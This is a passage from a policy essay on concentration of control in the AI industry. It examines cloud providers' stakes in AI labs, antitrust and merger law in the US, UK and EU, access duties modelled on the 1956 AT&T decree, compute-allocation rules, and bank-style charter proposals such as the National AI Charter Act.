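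Even a successful antitrust suit addresses only competition between sellers. Splitting AT&T gave seven boards control of the local networks, but each network remained a regional monopoly, and the decree did not give customers a vote in how the companies were run. If a judge split a dominant lab, two boards instead of one would decide how to train its models.

Congress would have to drop the requirement to prove misconduct for antitrust law to reach control that was gained lawfully. Senator Philip Hart proposed a law in the 1970s that would have let a court break up dominant firms without such proof, but it never passed. Critics usually object that this approach would punish success and weaken the motive to invent, an objection that has less force for people who think the race to build stronger models is already too fast. But Hart's proposal relied on market measures such as sales and profits,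 which would miss a lab that keeps its strongest model to itself. A law covering such a lab would need a different trigger, such as how much compute the lab controls or what its models can do.

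## Minority stakes, partnerships and mergers among AI firms

An antitrust suit usually comes after a company has become dominant. Merger law applies earlier, when one company buys all or part of another. It would probably stop a merger of two leading labs. The largest cloud providers, however, have bought minority stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic instead of trying to acquire them, and have signed contracts that make the labs long-term customers.

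### How a cloud provider gains influence without a takeover

A lab that needs computing power can sell shares to a cloud provider and spend the proceeds on that provider's servers. The provider may pay partly in cloud credits, which the lab cannot spend anywhere else. Either way, the provider gets much of its investment back as revenue and also owns part of the lab.

In January 2024 the FTC began a study of three such partnerships under section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it require companies to answer questions and hand over documents even when it is not investigating a particular violation. The study covered Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, and the FTC sent orders to all five companies. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports the FTC staff's findings, with many details anonymised to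 protect trade secrets.

Each cloud provider had shares in its lab or a right to some of its profits. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. One provider put that spending first in its list of strategic reasons for a partnership. Another noted that if its lab ran out of money, the provider could rent the servers to someone else or use them itself.

Some contracts also gave the investor a say in the lab's business. At least one provider was told in advance about important decisions. One lab effectively could not release a new model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. Providers saw confidential revenue figures and details of how the labs trained models, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. One provider called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model could compete.

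The staff worried that providers might ration computing power for other developers, that labs would find it hard to leave, and that providers would use what they learned to build competing products. Leaving can be slow for technical reasons alone. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and its public code suggests it was still moving them 17 months later.

The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, then the FTC's two Republican commissioners, objected to the section on possible harms, which *FTC Report On AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (Mackowski, Wise and Liberatore, 2025) discusses. The Lexington Institute dismissed the study in *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, saying it found nothing disturbing. But the staff had questioned only the five partners, and evidence of harm would have to come mainly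 from their rivals.

### From Amazon's investment to Amazon's profits

Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023 by buying convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. It invested another $4 billion in 2024. Amazon's and Google's notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026).

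Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years in return for Amazon's first $4 billion investment. Amazon could book the payments as cloud revenue as Anthropic used the servers. Amazon's cloud division had an operating margin of 37.7% in early 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *$960 Billion* (2026). At that margin, Amazon would earn about $1.5 billion of operating profit on the $4 billion, so the investment would have had a net cost of about $2.5 billion. The net cost was probably higher, since labs received discounts.

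Amazon's paper gains came from revaluing its Anthropic shares after other investors bought in at a higher price. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, of which $12.3 billion came from a revaluation after Anthropic's latest funding round. Amazon's total net income that quarter was $30.25 billion.

Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and owned 14.6% of it when it went public, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. That stake was worth about $161 billion at the $83 offering price. Each dollar invested at the $2.09 conversion price had become about $40 of shares. Amazon cannot convert the rest of its notes while it owns more than 12%, a limit it chose not to waive. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6%.

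Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google are now far larger than when the FTC studied them. Google has invested about $33 billion in Anthropic, including $10 billion at the time of the public offering, and owns 13.4% of the company. Anthropic must now spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, up from $4 billion, and about $121 billion with Google over seven years, up from $3 billion, whether or not it uses the servers.

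The financing also depends on Anthropic's business with its investors. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors), Amazon has given Anthropic a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

Cloud providers also sell Anthropic's Claude models. Many customers buy them through their cloud accounts, and the provider keeps a fee. Lichtenberg reports that these sales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic told investors that the arrangements let providers see its prices, and that providers might put their own computing needs, or those of Anthropic's competitors they had invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Lina Khan, who opened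 the FTC study when she chaired the agency, said in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

Microsoft and OpenAI partly loosened their ties in an October 2025 agreement. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. But the agreement left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI's shares, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

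### When a stake amounts to control

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, the main American merger law, forbids a company to buy "any part" of another's shares, even without gaining control, if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. Shares bought solely for investment are exempt, but a cloud provider that invests in an AI lab and also signs supply contracts with it would struggle to use that exemption.

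The closest precedent involves the chemical company du Pont, which owned 23% of General Motors and sold it finishes and fabrics for its cars. In 1957, some forty years after du Pont bought the stake, the Supreme Court held that the purchase violated section 7, because du Pont had probably won much of that business through its influence as a shareholder. A lower court then let du Pont keep the shares without most of their votes, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough and ordered a sale. Amazon and Google likewise own part of a large customer, Anthropic, and their shares have no votes.

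The government would still have to show probable harm to competition in some market. Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, so its investors have not shut out other cloud companies. Smaller labs that could not get chips might have a stronger complaint, but they would have to show that the partnerships caused the shortage. The agencies have not sued over any of the three partnerships. They also may not learn of new ones in advance, because companies must notify them of large acquisitions but generally not of purchases of non-voting shares.

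Section 8 of the same Act bars anyone from being a director or officer of two competing companies, with exceptions where the competing sales are small. According to the FTC study, one person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, leaving OpenAI's in 2023. Microsoft later took a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board and gave it up in July 2024. Section 8 mentions only directors and officers, so it would not stop a lab from contracting to give an investor the information a director would receive. OpenAI said it would keep briefing Microsoft in regular meetings.

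Britain's merger law has a lower threshold for control than the EU's. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives the buyer "material influence" over the target's policy. A stake above 25% usually suffices, and a smaller one can if the investor has other sources of influence, such as a board seat. A later move from material influence to actual control counts as a new merger. The CMA can review a deal only if the target has enough sales in Britain or the two firms together have a large enough share of some market there.

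The CMA reviewed all three partnerships and took none further:

- **Microsoft and OpenAI (March 2025).** It found that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had not moved up to control. The 2019 deal was far outside the four months that the law normally allows for a review.
- **Amazon and Anthropic (September 2024).** Anthropic's British business was too small for the CMA to have jurisdiction, so it did not need to decide whether Amazon had influence.
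- **Google and Anthropic (November 2024).** It found that Google had not gained material influence.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $386 million in all of 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. A new deal that gave Amazon material influence over Anthropic would probably meet the British size test today. The CMA's Microsoft decision is more worrying for anyone who relies on merger review, because influence that grows gradually may never produce one deal large enough to review in time.

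The EU's merger rules apply only when an investor gains lasting "decisive influence", which roughly means the power to determine or veto a company's strategy. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. British rules can also cover stakes that don't give control, as an older case shows. The Commission blocked the airline Ryanair from taking over its rival Aer Lingus but had no power to make Ryanair sell the nearly 30% stake it already owned. Britain's competition authority later ordered Ryanair to cut that stake to 5%.

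Neither Amazon nor Google controls Anthropic under any test based on votes, since the company's seven founders keep control through a single special share. Such tests give little weight to a supplier's power to leave the lab short of servers.

### Hiring the staff instead of buying the lab

A cloud company can also take over most of what makes a lab valuable without buying any of its shares, by hiring its leading researchers and licensing its technology. Microsoft did this with Inflection in March 2024, Amazon with Adept in June and Google with Character.AI in August. Inflection's former chief executive now runs Microsoft's AI division. In June 2025 Meta combined this method with a minority stake. It paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, in non-voting shares, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work.

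American merger law covers purchases of shares and assets, and it is unclear whether a team of employees is an asset. Britain's CMA took a broader view, deciding in September 2024 that Inflection's team and know-how, together with the licence, amounted to a business that Microsoft had acquired. It cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but could not review it after the EU's highest court limited the cases that national authorities may refer to the Commission.

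Blocking such a deal would be much easier than reversing it, because a court can order a company to sell shares but cannot order engineers to return to their old employer. A broad ban on hiring would mostly hurt the engineers.

### The Microsoft investigation and the Booker bill

The FTC opened a wider investigation of Microsoft in November 2024, under Khan, and has continued it under Ferguson. It is examining whether Microsoft's licences make Windows and Office harder or more expensive to use on rival clouds, and how Microsoft bundles AI into those products. By February 2026 the FTC had sent demands for information to at least six of Microsoft's competitors, according to News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices*. It has not announced a decision.

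About a third of the questions that the FTC sent to Microsoft in late 2024 were about AI, including whether investing in OpenAI had led Microsoft to drop its own projects. If so, the deal funded one lab but removed another potential one. The staff study offers some evidence for this, though it doesn't name Microsoft. Executives at one cloud provider had agreed that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a lab.

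Senator Cory Booker and four other Democrats proposed a more drastic remedy in April 2026. Their CLEAN Mergers Act would cover transactions of at least $10 billion that close between 20 January 2025 and 19 January 2029, according to PolicyRisk's *CLEAN Mergers Act*. Companies that merged before the bill became law would have to separate within 180 days, and those that merged later would have to keep the businesses under independent management during a review. A company could avoid a break-up only by proving in court that its deal did not harm competition, whereas the government normally has to prove that a deal does. Booker's office justifies the bill by alleging that political influence has corrupted merger review, in *Booker Introduces Legislation to Review and Unwind Anticompetitive Corporate Mergers*.

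The bill would probably do little about AI partnerships. Amazon's first $8 billion falls outside the dates the bill covers, and instalments of $5 billion fall below its threshold unless officials add them together. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in 2026 was large enough, but a rocket company and an AI developer hardly competed, so SpaceX could probably prove that the deal did no harm. Like ordinary merger law, the bill focuses on competition, but that purchase mattered mainly because it put more assets under one man's control.

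### Would forced sales spread control or starve the labs?

Defenders of the partnerships can argue that cloud companies' investments created rivals to those companies. Anthropic had operating losses of about $11 billion in 2024 and 2025, roughly the amount Amazon and Google had invested in it by 2025. It now competes with Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models. If Anthropic did not exist and its computing power were divided among the other four developers in proportion to their size, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the model layer would be about 2,840 instead of 2,200.

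Other investors might have provided the money, but probably not on that scale in 2023. Anthropic's revenue that year was $41 million, and it committed to spending about a hundred times that amount with Amazon. An investor that also sells the servers has more reason than a bank to take such a risk. A ban on these deals would therefore do the most harm to labs that haven't been founded yet.

Making Amazon and Google sell their stakes in Anthropic now would take no cash from the company, because the buyers would pay Amazon and Google. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its public offering, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and the offering raised additional money. In the Google search case, the Justice Department proposed making Google sell its AI stakes, including the one in Anthropic, but it dropped the idea in 2025, as Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns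 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic* notes.

Anthropic also had about $800 billion of computing commitments, so it will need to raise money again. Amazon's and Google's stakes are worth about $308 billion, nearly four times what the public offering raised, and selling them quickly would lower the price at which Anthropic could sell new shares. Amazon and Google could avoid this by distributing the shares to their own shareholders, as Standard Oil did.

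A sale would have little effect on control. According to Infobae, the non-voting shares become voting shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them. But the founders would still control the company.

If Anthropic's suppliers sold their stakes in it, they might be more likely to harm it. If Amazon withheld chips from Anthropic and this cut Anthropic's value by $100 billion, Amazon's stake would lose $14.6 billion. Without the stake, Amazon would lose only Anthropic's business as a customer. But the stake also gives Amazon a reason to favour Anthropic over smaller labs, and less reason to compete with it.

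The contracts between AI labs and their investors are a better target than the investors' shares. A statute could cap future stakes and ban clauses that require a lab to launch its models first on its investor's cloud or to give the investor its plans and training methods. Cloud providers could still finance new labs. Even under such a law, Anthropic would owe Amazon and Google at least $231 billion for servers and would depend on both to deliver them.

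## Duties to give rivals access

Under an access duty, the company that owns the servers keeps them, and a regulator or a court supervises how it treats rivals and customers. A separation law would instead deal with Anthropic's dependence on Amazon and Google by changing who owns the servers.

Access duties take several forms. Under an equal-terms duty, a firm must serve rivals at the same price and quality as its own businesses. An interoperability duty requires the firm to make its products work with other firms' products, and a data portability duty requires it to let customers take their data when they leave. Under compulsory licensing, the firm must let others use its patents or other protected knowledge, for a reasonable fee or for free.

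### The AT&T decree of 1956

The Justice Department sued AT&T in January 1949, 25 years before the case that broke it up. AT&T's operating companies bought all their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, which therefore had more than 90% of the market. The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three, make the operating companies buy equipment through competitive bidding, and make AT&T license its patents to anyone for a reasonable fee.

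The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Laboratories for military research, helped AT&T get the case frozen during the Korean War and later opposed a break-up. In 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents as its main concession. Its shares had risen about 11% relative to those of other large companies early that year, around the time its managers discussed a settlement with the Attorney General. Investors apparently did not expect licensing to cost the company much.

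The decree of January 1956 required AT&T to license all its existing patents for free and later ones for a reasonable fee. AT&T had previously charged licensees 1–6% of their sales. The free patents numbered 7,820, or 1.3% of all American patents in force, and 58% of them were mainly used outside telecommunications. The decree also barred AT&T from industries other than telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors built on the patents. A new patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on, even when those are free to use, so citations are a rough count of follow-on inventions. The study matched 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents that other inventors held, from the same year and field of technology and with the same number of citations by 1949.

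The two groups received citations at nearly the same rate until 1954. The Bell patents were then cited more often, until the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Between 1955 and 1960 other companies cited each Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the expected 0.115. Citations from young, small firms and individual inventors rose by 32%, and citations from everyone else by only 6%. Four large companies that already had licensing deals with Bell did not change their behaviour, which suggests that the decree caused the increase.

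Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Rivals could now make telephones with Bell's technology, but Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) kept this conclusion in the published version of the study.

The 17% may overstate the effect of licensing alone. The decree also kept AT&T out of other industries, so a start-up that used Bell's patents to make hearing aids, for example, did not have to fear Bell as a competitor. The decree therefore combined an access duty with a mild form of separation, and the duty worked only in industries where the separation applied.

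If Congress made a leading AI lab license its models, firms in businesses that the lab does not enter would probably benefit most. Rival labs would also gain some technology, but they would still need computing power and a way to reach customers.

### How the EU designates a gatekeeper

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes access duties on "gatekeepers", whether or not they have broken competition law. A gatekeeper is a company that has a significant impact on the EU market, holds an entrenched and durable position, and provides a "core platform service" that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers. Core platform services include cloud computing.

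A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it is large enough, according to Linklaters' *Are you a CPS provider?*:

- Its turnover in the EU was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or its average market value was at least €75 billion in the last year, and it offers the same service in at least three member states.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. If it has had that many for three years, the law presumes that its position is durable.

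The European Commission can also designate a company below these thresholds after a market investigation, which considers factors such as the company's size, how hard it is for customers to switch to a competitor, and whether it works in several layers of an industry. This route is important for cloud providers because their customers are mostly businesses, so user counts are a poor measure of their importance. For example, someone who watches a film on a streaming service may use Amazon's servers without being Amazon's customer.

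Once designated as a gatekeeper, a company has six months to comply. It can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, a study that argues for "cloud neutrality", identifies several duties that would matter for cloud providers. A gatekeeper may not obstruct customers who want to switch to other services, and it must let users take their data elsewhere. It may not use business customers' private data to compete with them or force them to use its own identification service.

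The Act's ban on using customers' data could help AI labs, since the FTC found that at least one cloud provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. But the Act's general duty to offer fair and equal access terms covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. The present rules would do little to help a lab that could not get chips from its cloud provider.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

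The Commission opened three investigations on 18 November 2025. Two were to determine whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure should be designated as gatekeepers, and the third whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing. According to PPC Land's *EU opens cloud gatekeeper probes for Amazon and Microsoft*, the third may lead the Commission to update the duties.

On 25 June 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that it should designate AWS and Azure, although neither meets the size thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gives the reasons. AWS and Azure are the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU and have led the market for years. Their capacity and investment seem to have grown well beyond their competitors', and customers find it expensive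 to leave. The Commission also called the companies' AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud, and thought that AWS and Azure were keeping much of the new demand that AI creates.

Amazon replied that its customers have plenty of choice and that designation could deter investment. It also argued that the EU's Data Act already regulates the cloud, according to ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*. The last point has some merit, because the Data Act will ban charges for switching providers from January 2027, so part of the benefit of designation would come without it.

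Microsoft complained that the Commission had overlooked Google's cloud and its Gemini models, according to Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*. European market shares support the Commission's choice. AWS has about 30% and Azure 25%, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, and Google is a distant third. Microsoft's objection is much stronger for frontier AI. Google has the strongest in-house lab of the three, and so the clearest motive to disadvantage independent labs, but these rules would not apply to its cloud.

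The Commission has not yet announced a final decision. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) described a draft due that month. On 30 November two people with knowledge of the matter said that the Commission would designate AWS and Azure within weeks and add new conditions, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. They would not say what those were. If the conditions include equal access to scarce computing power, they would matter far more to AI labs than the duties already in the Act.

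### Britain's voluntary approach

The CMA, Britain's competition authority, finished its cloud inquiry in July 2025 and found that Amazon and Microsoft each have significant market power, with up to 40% of British cloud spending apiece. Providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out of their clouds, and running one system across several clouds is technically difficult. Microsoft also charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charged Azure customers.

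The inquiry recommended formal investigations that could have given both cloud services "strategic market status", Britain's rough equivalent of gatekeeper status. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) explains that its board instead accepted voluntary changes in March 2026. Amazon and Microsoft agreed to drop egress fees for customers who switch, for at least 180 days, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other and to Google's. The commitments do not bind either company, as Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* points out.

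By October the CMA thought the companies could do more, and in November it began collecting evidence from cloud developers. It has used its formal powers only against Microsoft's business software, which in October it proposed to designate. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027. The CMA might then require Microsoft to sell its software on fair and equal terms whichever cloud the customer uses, according to Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026).

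These measures help ordinary businesses more than frontier labs. Moving 10 million gigabytes to another cloud would cost a lab $500,000 at an assumed egress fee of five cents a gigabyte. If the lab rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, it spends that much on rent every two and a half hours. Its main difficulty is finding another provider with 100,000 chips to spare.

### Sharing out too few chips

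Equal access is hard to define when a provider cannot serve everyone. Suppose a cloud provider has 90,000 new chips. Its own lab, A, wants 100,000. An independent lab, B, wants 60,000, and a start-up, C, wants 20,000. Together they want twice as many as there are. Suppose also that training a frontier model takes at least 50,000 chips at once. The provider could share them out in at least five ways (figures in thousands of chips):

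| Rule | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Who can train a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bidder first | 90 | 0 | 0 | A |
| In proportion to past use (60%, 35%, 5%) | 54 | 31.5 | 4.5 | A |
| In proportion to requests | 50 | 30 | 10 | A |
| Equal shares, with C's surplus divided between A and B | 35 | 35 | 20 | Nobody |
| Taking turns, six months each | 70, then 10 | 0, then 60 | 20 | A, then B |

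A lawyer could defend any of these as equal treatment. The auction charges everyone the same price, but Lab A pays that price to its own parent company. If A bids $4 an hour and B would have paid $3, A and its parent together give up only $3, so A can easily outbid B.

Sharing by past use preserves any advantage the provider's lab already has. Sharing by requests rewards exaggeration. If A asks for 150,000 chips instead of 100,000, its allocation rises to about 58,700 while B's falls to 23,500 and C's to 7,800. Equal shares leave every lab with too few chips for a frontier training run, which would please people who want AI to slow down but which the labs would see as a waste of hardware. Taking turns lets both A and B train, but B waits six months, longer than the roughly four months by which open-weight models trail the frontier. Both labs also need chips every day to serve their customers.

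In *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Illinois Central* (1910), the US Supreme Court upheld an order about how a railway shared out coal wagons among mines during a shortage. The order made the railway count the wagons it sent to collect its own fuel, which it had been leaving out. A regulator of AI compute would likewise have to count the chips that a provider gives to its own lab. Otherwise, the provider could treat all outsiders equally while keeping most of the hardware.

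Any of these rules would give the regulator some control over which labs can reach the frontier. This would spread control, since the owner would no longer decide alone, but the regulator would have to judge technical claims that the labs have a strong incentive to distort.

### Public compute

Governments can also widen access by providing computing power themselves. Since January 2024 the US National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time and other tools, many of them contributed by large technology companies. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, in July 2025.

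These programmes let academics study AI without a company's permission, which helps with safety research and checking developers' claims. But they are far too small to support a frontier lab. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 320 times as much compute as Isambard-AI provides. The British government plans to expand its public AI research computing twentyfold by 2030. Twenty machines like Isambard-AI would have about 109,000 chips, less than a fifth of what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers, was already using.

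A public programme as large as SpaceXAI's would cost about $11 billion a year, assuming $2 an hour for each of 615,000 H100-equivalents. A rich country could afford this, but during a chip shortage it would compete with the labs for the same supply, so a public cluster would at first redistribute compute rather than add to it. The cluster would still create another body able to train a strong model, which neither the EU's rules nor Britain's would do.

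### Does access spread dangerous capability?

If powerful AI can help people make weapons or break into computer systems, making such AI easier to build could be reckless. A duty to serve all customers on equal terms might even stop a cloud provider from turning away one with poor safety practices.

This objection is serious, but how serious depends on what the law makes a company share. Lower egress fees give hardly anyone a new capability. Renting chips to a start-up does give it new capability, but the provider can check who the customer is and cut off access later. Compulsory licensing of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, is the most dangerous form of sharing because nobody can recall the copies. The 1956 decree is a poor guide here because misuse of a transistor patent could do little damage.

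Lawmakers could limit the danger by allowing access only to approved customers, as Judge Mehta did when he ordered Google to share search data only with "qualified competitors". A cloud provider would then need the power to refuse customers on safety grounds, which it could abuse to keep out rivals. An independent body would have to decide appeals quickly, because a lab that waited a year for a ruling would fall too far behind to benefit from it.

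### Who stays in command

Access duties also leave the owner with most of its power. Patenting in Bell's fields rose after the break-up of the 1980s, whereas the earlier decree that made Bell license its patents for free had done almost nothing for telecommunications. The studies of the two remedies use different measures, but together they suggest that rivals needed a market without Bell as gatekeeper more than they needed its technology. A congressional subcommittee took much the same view in 1959, calling the decree "devoid of merit" and ineffective.

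A cloud owner subject to an access duty would likewise still make the most important decisions, including how many chips to order, which designs to buy, and when to open a data centre. It could design a service around its own lab's needs and then offer the same service to everyone.

As under a separation law, a provider could also escape the duties by no longer renting out its chips. A duty to treat cloud customers equally would give no one a right to use Meta's chips, since Meta has no cloud customers. To give rivals access, legislators would have to take some of Meta's chips or make it open a cloud business. Either would be a much bigger step than regulating a service that a company already sells.

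## Licences and charters for AI developers

Under an access duty, a cloud owner must serve its rivals but can train a stronger model without anyone's permission. A licensing law would let an official refuse permission. The United States has no such law for AI. Some states require large developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, but as of late November 2026 Congress had not enacted any of the mandatory federal rules its members had proposed, according to Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

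### Licences, charters and caps

A product licence allows a firm to sell a particular product. American drug companies need approval for each new drug, and an AI developer might need a licence for each model it releases. An activity licence allows a firm to do a kind of work. Airlines need one to carry passengers, and an AI developer might need one to train any model that uses more than a set amount of compute. A lab that kept its best model for internal use would not need a product licence for it, but would need an activity licence before training it.

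The terms of a charter can cover who owns the firm, who sits on its board and what other businesses it runs. A cap sets the largest size, or the most compute, that any one firm may have, without any application and however well the firm behaves. Charters and caps can limit concentration directly, while product and activity licences leave ownership as it is and give a regulator the power to refuse permission.

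The usual argument for requiring AI developers to get permission in advance is the risk of catastrophe. Common Dreams' opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that courts can make a chemical company pay its victims after an explosion, but nobody could pay for a catastrophic or existential harm. This is a good reason to license dangerous models, but it does not explain why a licence should also regulate who owns the developer. The usual model for regulating ownership is banking.

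### What a bank charter demands

The federal government has chartered national banks since 1863. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury, reviews a new bank's capital, business plan and managers before the bank opens. Federal law limits the bank to banking and closely related work. The bank needs at least five directors, who must normally be American citizens and own some of its shares.

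Anyone who wants to buy control of a bank must first notify the regulators, who usually presume that 10% of the votes gives control. Regulators can refuse a buyer they consider incompetent or dishonest, and they can remove a director or executive and ban that person from the industry. Under similar rules for AI developers, SpaceX would have needed a regulator's consent to buy xAI in 2026, and the regulator could have considered whether one man should control so much.

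When Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816, the government took a fifth of the shares and the US president appointed five of the 25 directors. In 1833 the government's directors complained that the bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, kept them off the committee that made the important decisions. A minority of public directors may learn a good deal about a company without being able to change what it does.

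Charters alone did not keep American banking dispersed. The country had more than 14,000 commercial banks in 1984 and about 4,000 forty years later. Failures account for part of the decline, but much of it followed after states and Congress relaxed the limits that had kept banks small by restricting where they could open branches and buy other banks.

### The National AI Charter Act

On 1 October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, published a framework for a National AI Charter Act. It is an outline for legislation and not yet a bill. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) gives its main terms:

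- Congress itself would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would approve smaller ones and supervise them all.
- Every charter would need renewal after ten years.
- Each board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board.
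- A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It could not take part in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals.
- AI companies could not hold shares in one another, share board members or sign exclusive bundling deals.
- High-risk systems would need to pass tests in government facilities and win federal approval before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

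Executives would certify their company's compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The framework also contains rules on data and labour, and a tax on certain uses of personal data that would fund payments to the public. It would leave state laws in force, and states could adopt stricter ones.

The $1 billion threshold is low for this industry. Amazon's stake in Anthropic implies a company value of about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, roughly 1,100 times the threshold. A start-up with a few dozen employees and one promising product can also be worth $1 billion. Both would need an act of Congress, although the start-up could not train a frontier model. If a hundred companies were above the threshold, Congress would have to decide roughly ten renewals a year, as well as every new application.

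The Second Bank of the United States shows the risk of having legislators decide whether to renew a powerful company's charter. The bank's charter ran for twenty years. Its president, Nicholas Biddle, applied for renewal four years early, in the election year of 1832, and Congress agreed, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill. The bank lent money to politicians and editors, and it paid Senator Daniel Webster, one of its main defenders, for legal work. After Jackson moved the government's deposits elsewhere, Biddle cut back lending sharply, partly to show the country that it needed the bank. An AI developer facing renewal would have similar reasons to court members of Congress, and could cause hardship by withdrawing its services. Congress later gave national banks perpetual charters and let officials decide which banks received them.

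The most severe sanction would be revoking the charter, which Common Dreams calls "essentially" a corporate death penalty. Bank regulators have comparable powers, but they usually close a failing bank by appointing a receiver, who often sells it to a healthier one. A closed AI developer's assets would probably go to its competitors too. If regulators had shut down OpenAI at the end of 2025 and its compute had gone to the other four leading developers in proportion to their size, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration for the model layer would have risen from about 2,200 to about 2,750. Regulators may therefore hesitate to revoke a large developer's charter, and the developer will know it, so the threat is more believable against a smaller company.

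### Who would have to choose

Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework does not define "AI company" or explain how its restrictions apply to particular corporate structures. The framework's effect on concentration would depend mostly on these details.

Asked at an event in Washington on 1 December, Jayapal said that Amazon Web Services would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026). Amazon has its headquarters in her district. It would surely keep the cloud, which earns most of its operating profit, and sell or close the business that develops its Nova models.

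That might not be enough. If owning AI infrastructure makes Amazon an AI company, the ban on retail would apply to it, and Amazon would have to give up either its cloud business or its retail business. If it doesn't, a cloud provider that develops no models would need no charter and would escape the other terms, including the ban on holding shares in AI companies. Congress could write a definition that avoids both results, but each clause would have to treat infrastructure owners and model developers differently.

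Jayapal's ban on search would divide Google more strictly than Ramzanali's draft bill, which would let the search company keep Gemini. The ban would put Google's models, search engine and data centres in three separate companies. Google's search engine uses AI models throughout, so a broad definition of an AI company would also cover the search company, which would then break the law simply by running a search engine. Meta would have to separate its lab from its social networks, and possibly from its data centres.

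The ban on cross-shareholdings would end Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. It would cover non-voting stakes, unlike the plan of Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the Senate in Michigan. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026) would make Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta give up "controlling interests" in frontier AI companies. Amazon and Google do not control Anthropic, so El-Sayed's plan would make them give up their in-house labs but let them keep their stakes in Anthropic.

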